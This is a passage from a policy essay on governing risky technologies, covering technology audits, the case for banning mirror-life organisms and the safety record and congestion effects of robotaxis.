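3. *Secure an alternative.* Researchers will resist a rule that stops their work. The government could first pay for a fast screening service that any small company can use.
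4. *Build a coalition of those who gain.* Companies that already screen lose customers to cheaper rivals that do not, as DuPont lost business to European producers. They have a commercial reason to support a law that binds everyone.
5. *Include review dates.* The law could require an independent review after three years and lapse after five unless legislators renew it.

A rule triggered by the size of one year's ozone hole would have relaxed controls after 2025 and tightened them after 2026, both because of the weather. An average over several years, or the measured level of the chemicals, would be a better trigger. The people who take the measurements should not be the ones who would have to pay for tighter controls.

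The coalition also carries a risk, because companies that gain from a rule will try to shape it and may ask for expensive requirements that keep small competitors out. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 or 30 years when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. Reformers should therefore write down what they will not concede before they seek allies.

### Technology audits and anticipatory governance

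Greely argues that attention usually ends once a rule or technology is adopted. Politicians take credit for acting and have little reason to find out whether their actions worked. Even good forecasts miss a great deal. For example, nobody who saw the first cars would have predicted that they would lead to lung disease, a warmer planet and drive-in cinemas.

Greely's remedy is the technology audit. A group of up to ten experts would track one technology worldwide and report regularly on how it has changed, who uses it and where, what benefits and risks have appeared, and what should be done. The group would publish a draft for comment before the final report, and an umbrella organisation would decide which technologies to follow and for how long. The first subjects he suggests include human genome editing, artificial intelligence and new energy technologies. His figures imply that all the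 groups together would cost $25 million to $50 million a year.

He calls this a proposal or perhaps a thought experiment. The closest existing body he knows of is the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, set up in 2020, and after two years he did not think it had proved the idea's worth. An audit also comes late in the Collingridge dilemma, when companies and users already have a stake in the technology, so he wants funding that interested parties can't cut off and that doesn't come from commercial firms. Legislators would find an audit's findings harder to ignore if they fed directly into a review scheduled by law.

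Anticipatory governance applies the same habits from the start. Böhme (2025), in *Anticipatory governance*, describes it as using foresight, involving the people affected early, building ethical principles into the design, and correcting course as evidence arrives. This could mean a pilot zone or a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under temporary rules while officials watch. Böhme wants policymakers to ask "What if we're wrong?" and then build ways of finding out. This is sensible advice for grey balls, but Böhme only illustrates how it might work and gives no evidence that places that practise it do better.

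### Where the method fails

People study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, but it had unusual advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and CFCs were only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Progress was harder without those advantages, even within the same treaty. In 1992 the parties added methyl bromide, a fumigant that kills pests in soil and cargo, and it was due to be phased out by 2005. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston (2026), in *Exceptional use*, found that exemptions kept it in use in 36 of California's 58 counties between 2016 and 2022. Reinstein also led the American side in the first climate negotiations, which achieved much less despite an experienced negotiator and a serious warning.

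Laws passed in a crisis can also overreach or address the wrong danger. A 2008 paper by Birkland, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, found that the focus on homeland security after the 11 September 2001 attacks drew attention away from natural disasters and weakened the government's ability to manage them, as Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the flow of new drugs, although others pointed out that the number had begun to fall before the law passed.

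Review dates offer less protection than they appear to. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A review is more likely to matter if the law says what evidence would justify renewal and gives an independent body access to that evidence.

The method depends most of all on a warning shot, a harm small enough to survive and clear enough to reveal a larger danger. Suppose each incident with some technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing devastation, and governments act only after three incidents. The chance of devastation before they act is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If each incident has a 50 per cent chance, the figure rises to 87.5 per cent. The finding that policy windows tend to open only after several events is therefore much more worrying for a suspected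 black ball than for oil spills.

Bostrom's types of vulnerability differ in how much warning they give. Type 2b, in which many small harms add up, may give years of warning if somebody is measuring the damage, as with the ozone layer. In type 1, where a few people can cause mass destruction, a crude bomb might serve as a warning, but a sufficiently lethal pathogen would not. A near miss, such as the Cuban missile crisis, may warn rival powers. Within a year of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but they went on to build many more warheads. A type 0 accident, in which nobody suspects the danger, might give no warning.

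If a technology's first accident could be too destructive to recover from, something has to prompt reform before any harm occurs, such as a laboratory result that removes one of the remaining obstacles to building it. Reformers then cannot point to victims or to visible damage like the ozone hole. They have to persuade people with arguments about a harm that has not happened yet, as the biologists did before Asilomar.

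## Mirror life, a suspected black ball found in advance

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life mostly uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Mirror life would be an organism with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once. Scientists mostly worry about mirror bacteria, which would be the simplest kind.

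A mirror bacterium kept apart from other life would behave much like an ordinary one, but the danger is in how it would interact with other organisms. Their molecules recognise each other largely by shape, and a reversed molecule doesn't fit. The synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*: "My left glove won't fit my right hand." The viruses that kill most bacteria could not reproduce inside a mirror bacterium, and microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it. Human, animal and plant immune systems might not detect it until it had multiplied.

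### How scientists came to worry

The idea that mirror life could be dangerous dates back at least to 1992, when scientists wrote in *Science* that such organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). But for three decades nobody assessed the risk thoroughly, and some researchers saw mirror life as attractive and safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis presented it in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

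If other organisms can't infect or digest a life form, it may seem safely separate from them, but they also can't limit its spread. Both the hope and the fear about mirror life came from this property.

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which summarised a technical report of almost 300 pages. The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity experts. Church and some other members had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Most of the group had initially doubted that the risk was serious.

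They had no mirror bacterium to test, so they relied on experiments with mirror molecules and on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Their argument has four steps:

1. *Growth.* Some nutrients have no handedness, and many natural environments contain enough of them to feed common bacteria.
2. *Infection.* Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally lets immune cells recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
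3. *Spread.* With few natural enemies, the bacteria could persist outside their hosts, and animals and people could carry them to new places.
4. *Control.* Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could apply them across whole ecosystems.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans, but they gave no probability. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

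They judged the capability to be at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) still gave 10 to 30 years. Forecasts of this length have a poor record, so it would be unwise to treat the decade as guaranteed. AI could also speed up the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), although AI models still predict mirror components badly because there is little data to train them on.

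### Could mirror bacteria thrive?

The first doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that this would slow its growth and put it at a disadvantage against ordinary competitors. They also say nobody knows whether natural environments contain mixtures that would poison it. But they reply that a population grows whenever births exceed deaths, and that a mirror bacterium would escape many of the usual causes of death.

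Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that divided at a quarter of that rate but died at 15 per cent of it would double in number about once a week. If they died at 30 per cent of the ordinary rate, they would disappear. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium, so the argument shows that an invasion is possible but not how likely it is.

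The second doubt is about immunity. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that the anthrax bacterium has a natural coat of a mirror amino acid, and that a vaccine based on this coat led to antibodies against it. They conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless", though they would not want to rely on its remaining defences. Ireland reports another objection, that the sugar chains the immune system uses to tell self from non-self already vary in handedness between species.

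Cooper and Sweere agree that some defences would still work. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos, for example, without a matching receptor. But many defences need a signal from another part of the immune system, and that signal usually depends on molecular handedness. They compare this with two inherited disorders that each disable one part of the immune system. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria might evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

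The comparison has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. People with these disorders are infected by ordinary bacteria, many of which have evolved ways to attach to human tissue and damage it. Those mechanisms would probably not work in mirror form, so a mirror infection might progress more slowly.

Imperiale and Casadevall raise the possibility that mirror life already exists among the estimated 99 per cent of microbes that biologists cannot grow in the laboratory. If so, the living world has been coping with it all along. They stress that there is no evidence for this and that most scientists think it is false. A search for such microbes would still be worthwhile, because finding one would be a good reason to give mirror life a lighter label.

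Experts also disagree about treatment. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found in computer models that antibiotics bind less strongly to the mirror versions of their targets. Cooper and Sweere think a few existing antibiotics should still work because their action doesn't depend on handedness. However, antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system, and that help might be missing.

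Researchers can test many of these points without a mirror organism, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that already exist. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge gaps that scientists could fill without making mirror life easier to create. These experiments deserve priority because their results could either strengthen or weaken the case for calling mirror life a black ball.

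### What a ban would cost, and where to draw the line

Mirror molecules are useful because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror drug could last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. Mirror molecules are hard to make in quantity, so some scientists have proposed using mirror bacteria to produce them. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion so far for concentrating on the dangers.

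Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make the molecules by other means. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) agrees, and finds few foreseeable benefits from the organisms beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. A ban would therefore give up the savings in money and time from making the molecules in living organisms rather than by chemical synthesis, which could still matter to patients if synthesis remains expensive.

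Imperiale and Casadevall assess mirror life with three questions they developed for dangerous experiments on viruses: whether the work addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether people can minimise the risks. Mirror molecules largely pass, but mirror organisms fail the first question, because there are safer ways to get the benefits, and the third, because even a remote chance of escape is too much if it could threaten humanity's existence. They add that making commercial quantities of anything in the highest-security laboratories would be impractical.

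Supporters of the research might propose built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Cooper and Sweere think this could work well against accidents, but somebody could later produce a version without the safeguard. They also cite a count of roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. Fewer than two recorded cases a year worldwide is tolerable for most germs, but not for one that nobody could remove from the environment.

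Hardly any experts want to restrict ordinary mirror molecules, and few defend making a mirror organism. They disagree about the steps between the two. Adamala and colleagues would stop short of making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring sales of certain mirror components. They want most research on artificial cells to continue.

The mirror ribosome is harder to classify. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be difficult to enforce once many companies had the technology. Drawing the line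 at the ribosome would leave a wider safety margin but would rule out more useful research.

At a debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). Narrow lines are easier to agree on and check, but governments would have to revise them as new methods appear, which is why Adamala and colleagues also ask for regular reviews.

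### From a warning to a funding ban

A series of meetings followed the 2024 article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which was set up to discuss the risk, supported many of them. In 2025 participants at a biotechnology conference named after Asilomar signed a statement urging that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur hosted a two-day conference in June, which *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) summarises, and the US National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes another workshop, which drew more than 125 people. Participants there talked about how rules and public discussion could develop alongside the science, not about whether the work should ever happen.

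Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, the British research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

International bodies took up the subject in 2026. WHO published its explanation in February, and in March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* advised governments to agree on red lines and set up a global forum well before anyone can build a mirror organism. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly stated that such organisms "should never be created", and that the British government has committed to work on the risk. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations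 for governments, and its four co-chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and the president of a Chinese research institute.

None of these statements is binding. The strongest rule so far is a policy that the United States Government (2026) published on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

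The policy doesn't stop privately funded work, which would take further legislation, but institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report any such work each year. It covers research with a "substantial risk" of producing a banned outcome but doesn't mention earlier steps such as the mirror ribosome, so reviewers will have to decide which of these steps come close enough to count. Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November.

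Scientists have criticised the policy mainly for its effects on other research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Huxiu's *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), a Chinese article from September, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules and thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The article also reports that no government had yet banned mirror life research by law and that scientists disagreed about doing so now. If the mirror life rule stays attached to a disputed policy, it could be dropped along with it, so a short, separate law would be safer.

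The agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund also helped pay for the workshop with 125 participants and runs the secretariat of the Carnegie group. Sweere works for the fund, and Cooper was one of the 38 authors. David Relman, another of the 38, co-wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), which calls the emerging consensus a rare opportunity to prevent a global threat. WHO relies largely on the 2024 analysis. Imperiale and Casadevall are more independent, since they were not among the 38 and used their own test, but they also took their account of the danger from that analysis. The field most needs an immunologist or ecologist from outside the campaign to try to prove it wrong.

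### Type, label and the cost of each error

In 2019 mirror life resembled a type 0 danger, the kind that people cause by accident because they don't suspect it. The researchers wanted to build it for its own sake, not to beat a rival, and believed it would be safe. The 2024 warning made the danger widely known, so people are now much less likely to cause it unknowingly.

The warning did not remove the danger that someone would build mirror life knowingly. Building it would cost $500 million, which only a government or a very rich organisation could afford. For now, the main worry is therefore type 2a, perhaps a state that wants a weapon or fears that a rival is developing one. Type 1 becomes more important as the price falls. If the price halved every two years, it would reach $1 million in about 18 years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that progress could widen the range of people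 able to try. A restriction that works in 2030 might therefore be inadequate in 2050.

"Suspected black ball" seems the right label for mirror life. The worst scenario would clearly pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation, through infection or the loss of crops and livestock. But each step towards that scenario is uncertain, and nobody has published a probability that deserves much trust.

The earlier decision rule can show how likely the scenario must be to justify a ban on mirror organisms. Suppose the ban made some medicines more expensive and so caused 10,000 deaths a year for 30 years, or 300,000 in all. Suppose also that, without the ban, somebody would build and release a mirror organism, and that the ban would prevent a fifth of the expected loss. With a loss of 1.2 billion lives, the ban is worthwhile if the chance that mirror life is a black ball exceeds 0.125 per cent, or 1 in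 800.

A sceptic who gave each of the four steps (growth, infection, spread and failed control) a 20 per cent chance would put the chance of all four at 0.16 per cent, and should still support the ban. At 10 per cent each, the chance of all four would be 0.01 per cent, and the ban would not be worthwhile. Multiplying these chances probably understates the risk, because the steps share a cause. If mirror bacteria can evade immune systems, they are more likely to evade predators as well.

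A mistaken ban would also be far easier to reverse than an escape of mirror organisms. The same reasoning doesn't justify banning mirror molecules, which offer most of the benefit and little of the danger.

Restricting the technology is thus a reasonable first response. Bans tend to work when a technology needs expensive facilities and hardly anyone wants it, and both are currently true of mirror life. But *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that some people will break any rule. Society can usually limit the damage rule-breakers do with other dangerous technologies, but it might not be able to with mirror life. Governments therefore also need ways to detect violations early, and research on detection and treatment should start long before anyone expects to use it.

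### Why it was possible to act early

Scientists could learn that mirror life might be dangerous without building it, because mirror molecules already existed and decades of experiments had shown how living things react to them. The people best able to build a mirror organism also led the warning, which made it hard to dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to science. Their work depended on a small number of public funders and charities, so a few grant decisions could change the direction of the field.

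It also helped that researchers had little to lose by giving up mirror life. According to Ireland, the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is actively trying to create mirror bacteria. No company sells products that contain them, and researchers who abandoned the goal could keep working on mirror molecules or artificial cells.

Some of this would also work in a field with large commercial interests. Companies could test components before building the whole, and agree in advance which results would make them stop. But the people who understood the danger best might have salaries and shares that depended on going ahead, and private investors could replace a public funder that withdrew. The dispute over the mirror ribosome may be an early sign of this problem, since agreement is weakest at the step with the most obvious value to manufacturers, even though the industry is still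 small.

The success of a warning depends largely on whether a company can sell the useful part of a technology without the dangerous part. Mirror drugs can be made without mirror bacteria, just as refrigerators turned out not to need CFCs. If customers are paying for the dangerous capability itself, a ban would take away the product, and a warning from 38 scientists would probably not be enough.

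## Driverless cars in cities, a grey ball

A driverless car drives itself, with nobody inside ready to take the wheel. Most of those in cities are robotaxis, which passengers order through an app. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had by then covered more than 240 million km with no driver. Unlike mirror life, which is still at least a decade away and which hardly anybody wants, robotaxis already have paying customers.

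Bostrom does not assign driverless cars a colour, but they seem to be a grey ball. They are clearly not black. If an attacker took over all 3,871 cars in Waymo's 2026 recall and each killed ten people, about 39,000 people would die, far below the threshold of 1.2 billion. They are not white either, because they can add traffic, block streets and put drivers out of work. Their effects depend mostly on the rules, since the same car could take four commuters to a railway station or circle the block empty to avoid a parking fee.

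If driverless cars were given a second label for the group that suffers most, it would be darker than grey. Private hire drivers told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, that they are desperately worried about their livelihoods. The Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also reports that wheelchair users cannot board the cars now on trial, and that the companies plan to run the cars without a driver who could help.

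### How often they crash

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports that operators filed with the federal road safety agency between 2021 and 2024. Operators must report even slight contacts, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met this standard (Carrier Management, 2026). Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and 64 of the remaining crashes involved its cars operating without a driver.

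Those Waymo cars had covered about 50 million miles with 64 counted crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 900,509 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. With so few Waymo crashes, chance could move its rate by about a quarter in either direction, but even the upper end would be some 60 per cent below the human rate. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters more, because the difference would shrink to 37 per cent if they had wrongly dismissed as many as they kept.

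IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also gives the results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had roughly two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result a lot. San Francisco is probably a better guide than Phoenix to how driverless cars would perform in an old, crowded city.

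Other studies had similar results. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, a team at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with human driving, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Waymo took part in that study too, but claims are a useful check because claimants have a reason to report the damage.

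Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This requires no mileage data, so it can include every operator, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. A language model sorted the operators' written accounts into the categories used in federal statistics. Crashes with no other road user made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between a fifth and just over half as large, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they ran into someone else.

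Jang also found that injury figures can mislead because many driverless cars are empty. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones, but about half of the driverless cars had no passenger to hurt. In crashes where the driverless car was carrying somebody, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty seats account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap. The same problem affects IIHS's finding that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, and IIHS did not try to correct for it.

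It is still unclear whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, and human drivers would have had only two or three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

### When many cars fail together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan, about a hundred of them according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The Chinese financial technology site FintecDaily (2026) quotes a passenger whose screen displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. The police reported no injuries and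 provisionally blamed a system failure. By early September Apollo Go had still not published the cause.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped. Stopping is usually the safest response for a single car that can't interpret its surroundings, but when a whole fleet stops, it can block ambulances and fire engines. Human drivers also make mistakes, but rarely the same one at the same time. This is Manheim's point about shared dependencies, a risk that a crash rate per million miles does not measure.

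Cars that share software can also repeat the same mistake in many places. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, starting on 11 November, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo has paused freeway rides everywhere. It says the US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

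The IIHS comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo didn't use them in those years. Collision Repair Mag reports this, but many headlines left it out. The safety record therefore doesn't cover the roads where the most worrying recent failures happened. When driverless cars move to a new kind of road or a new country, regulators should treat them partly as a new product.

The worst incident shows why they also need the data. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business a little over a year later.

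### What empty cars do to the safety gain

A robotaxi uses the road without carrying anybody when it drives to its next passenger. In the federal files, 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. If empty and occupied cars crashed equally often per mile, about half of the miles driven would be empty. But empty cars may use different roads at different times, so the crash figure is only weak evidence of how much driving is empty.

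Human ride-hailing offers a more direct measurement of how far cars travel without passengers. Alejandro Henao drove for Uber and Lyft in Denver and recorded every mile. He and Wesley Marshall reported in *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (2019) that he had no passenger for at least 41 per cent of the distance. The share might be lower for a large robotaxi fleet, since one company can position all its cars, or higher, since there are no drivers to tire of waiting and go home.

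Empty driving reduces the safety gain because people in their own cars do very little of it. If r is the crash rate per mile and e is the share of miles driven empty, the crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is r/(1 − e). With an empty share of 40 per cent, Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles becomes 2.13 per million passenger-carrying miles. This is 47 per cent below the human rate of 4.06, compared with 68 per cent below when all miles are counted. The advantage would disappear if the cars ran empty for 68 per cent of their miles.

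The effect on safety also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi trip is safer than driving, but it adds a car to the road if the passenger would have taken the metro. On the same figures, and ignoring the few crashes that buses cause, a robotaxi fleet prevents crashes only if more than about 53 per cent of its passenger miles replace driving. Rules that keep people on public transport therefore serve partly to improve safety.

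Ride-hailing is also the nearest precedent for how driverless cars might affect congestion. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, modelled San Francisco traffic with and without ride-hailing. The hours that weekday traffic lost to delay grew by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, compared with 22 per cent in the model without ride-hailing.

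Robotaxi fleets are still too small to show whether they will do the same. More than half a million trips a week, spread over the 3,871 recalled cars, would be about 18 trips per car per day, or fewer if the fleet has grown since May. That is good business, but the trips are a tiny share of travel in the cities involved.

### What earlier forecasts got right

In 2018 Mustapha Harb and colleagues published an experiment, *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, that simulated owning a driverless car. They gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours in one week, whom they could send on errands alone. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83 per cent. A larger version with 43 households around Sacramento, *Glimpse of the Future* (2022), found a rise of 60 per cent, more than half of it from driving with no household member in the car. Trips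 by public transport fell by 70 per cent.

The chauffeurs were free and available for only a week, so some of this was probably novelty, and people may have saved up errands. The experiments also differ from the fleets of 2026, because a robotaxi passenger pays for each trip and can't send the car across town to collect a parcel for free. The forecast is therefore still untested, but it remains the best warning about what could happen once people own driverless cars.

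In *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, simulated an ordinary day's trips in Lisbon with driverless vehicles in place of all cars and buses. The result depended on whether strangers shared a car and whether the metro kept running.

| Simulated system in Lisbon | Change in distance driven over a day |
| --- | --- |
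| Shared cars, with the metro | +6% |
| Shared cars, no metro | +22% |
| One party at a time, with the metro | +44% |
| One party at a time, no metro | +89% |

In the best case, about a tenth of the cars were enough to serve everybody, and the city no longer needed on-street parking. Even then, total driving rose slightly. The study also found that total driving rose by 30 to 90 per cent during a transition in which private cars still made half of the motorised trips.

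Robotaxis today mostly carry one party at a time in cities that have kept their public transport, so they seem closest to the third row. Operators have added robotaxis alongside private cars, and no city has tried replacing all private cars at once, as the simulation assumed. The finding that nine in ten cars could disappear describes what a city could achieve if it removed the old cars, and such a reduction is unlikely without a policy.

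Forecasts of the date were little better. Claims Journal's *London Not Ready for Driverless Cars Before 2030s* (2018) reports that the British government expected driverless cars by 2021, while the London Assembly thought 2030 to 2040 more realistic for widespread use. The government was wrong, and the Assembly may still be right about London. But driverless cars reached San Francisco and Wuhan before 2030, so anyone there who had planned for that date would have been unprepared.

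### Sharing, parking and pedestrians

Whether strangers will share a car depends more on price than on technology. A passenger who shares gives up privacy and a few minutes, and will usually want a discount. If road space is free, sharing saves the operator only the cost of running a second car, which is lower when there is no driver to pay. A road charge increases that saving by making the second car more expensive to run.

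Parking charges can make traffic worse when cars can drive themselves. The transport scholar Adam Millard-Ball estimated in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (2019) that a driverless car could cruise around for about 50 cents an hour, less than almost any city-centre parking space costs. He calculated that 2,000 cars doing this in downtown San Francisco could slow traffic to below 2 miles per hour. Owners would have no reason to keep their cars out of the jam, because driving slowly uses less energy. Cities have spent decades raising parking prices to discourage driving, but for driverless cars this works only if they also charge for using the road.

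In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which two players head for a collision and each hopes the other will give way. The pedestrian wants to cross at once, the driver wants to keep going, and both want to avoid a crash. Pedestrians usually wait because a human driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive.

Let G be what the pedestrian gains by crossing at once, H the harm from being hit, and q the chance that the car fails to stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if (1 − q) × G > q × H, which means q must be below G/(G + H). If crossing at once is worth 10 cents and being hit would be as bad as losing €1 million, q must be below one in ten million. Few people would trust a human driver to be that reliable. If they come to trust the software, they can step into the road whenever they like, and the car will always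 have to give way.

Millard-Ball thinks this could lead to streets where people walk freely and cars crawl. It could also lead to fences and heavy fines for jaywalking, or people might keep driving themselves because driverless cars would be too slow. Operators can also program their cars to be more assertive, which would raise q again. The outcome is a political choice, and if a city doesn't make it, the operators will. Waymo's safety record gives pedestrians some reason to trust driverless cars, though nobody has shown that one would stop 9,999,999 times out of ten million.

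### A charge on empty kilometres

Suppose a city has 5,000 robotaxis that each drive 300 km a day, 40 per cent of it empty. That is 600,000 empty km a day. A charge of €0.20 per empty km would raise €120,000 a day, or about €44 million a year. If the operators passed the full charge on to passengers, it would add about 13 cents to each of the 900,000 km driven with passengers, or 67 cents to a 5 km trip.

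The charge is more useful for changing behaviour than for raising money. If the operators carried the same passengers the same distance but cut the empty share to 30 per cent, empty driving would fall by 214,000 km to about 386,000 km, and they would save €43,000 a day. They could do this by matching cars to nearby passengers and parking between trips, so the city has to provide places for the cars to wait.

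The right price depends on what the car would do otherwise. A robotaxi circling at 15 km/h pays €3 an hour under this charge, so if parking costs €4 an hour, it will keep circling. In a jam, at 5 km/h, it pays only €1 an hour, although that is when it does most harm. Charging by the minute would therefore work better than charging by the kilometre in the busiest streets.

Privately owned driverless cars would need a higher charge per km. A commuter who lives 10 km from an office where parking costs €20 a day could send the car home empty in the morning and have it return in the evening. This would add 20 km and double the car's daily distance. Electricity and wear might cost €2 and the charge, at €0.20 per km, would add €4, so the commuter would still save €14. The charge would have to exceed €0.90 per km before parking became cheaper. A city should set a rate that high before many people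 own such cars, because afterwards it would be taking away a saving that voters already had.

Operators can fairly object that a charge on empty robotaxis alone would penalise cars that crash less, while a person driving alone in a large car pays nothing. That is a good reason to charge all cars for scarce road space and add a supplement for driving empty. According to the mayor's transport strategy, quoted by the London Assembly (2025), 75 per cent of London's congestion is caused by too much demand for limited street space, and traffic management alone cannot solve it. The same is true when the cars are driverless.

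### Reforms that the cars make easier

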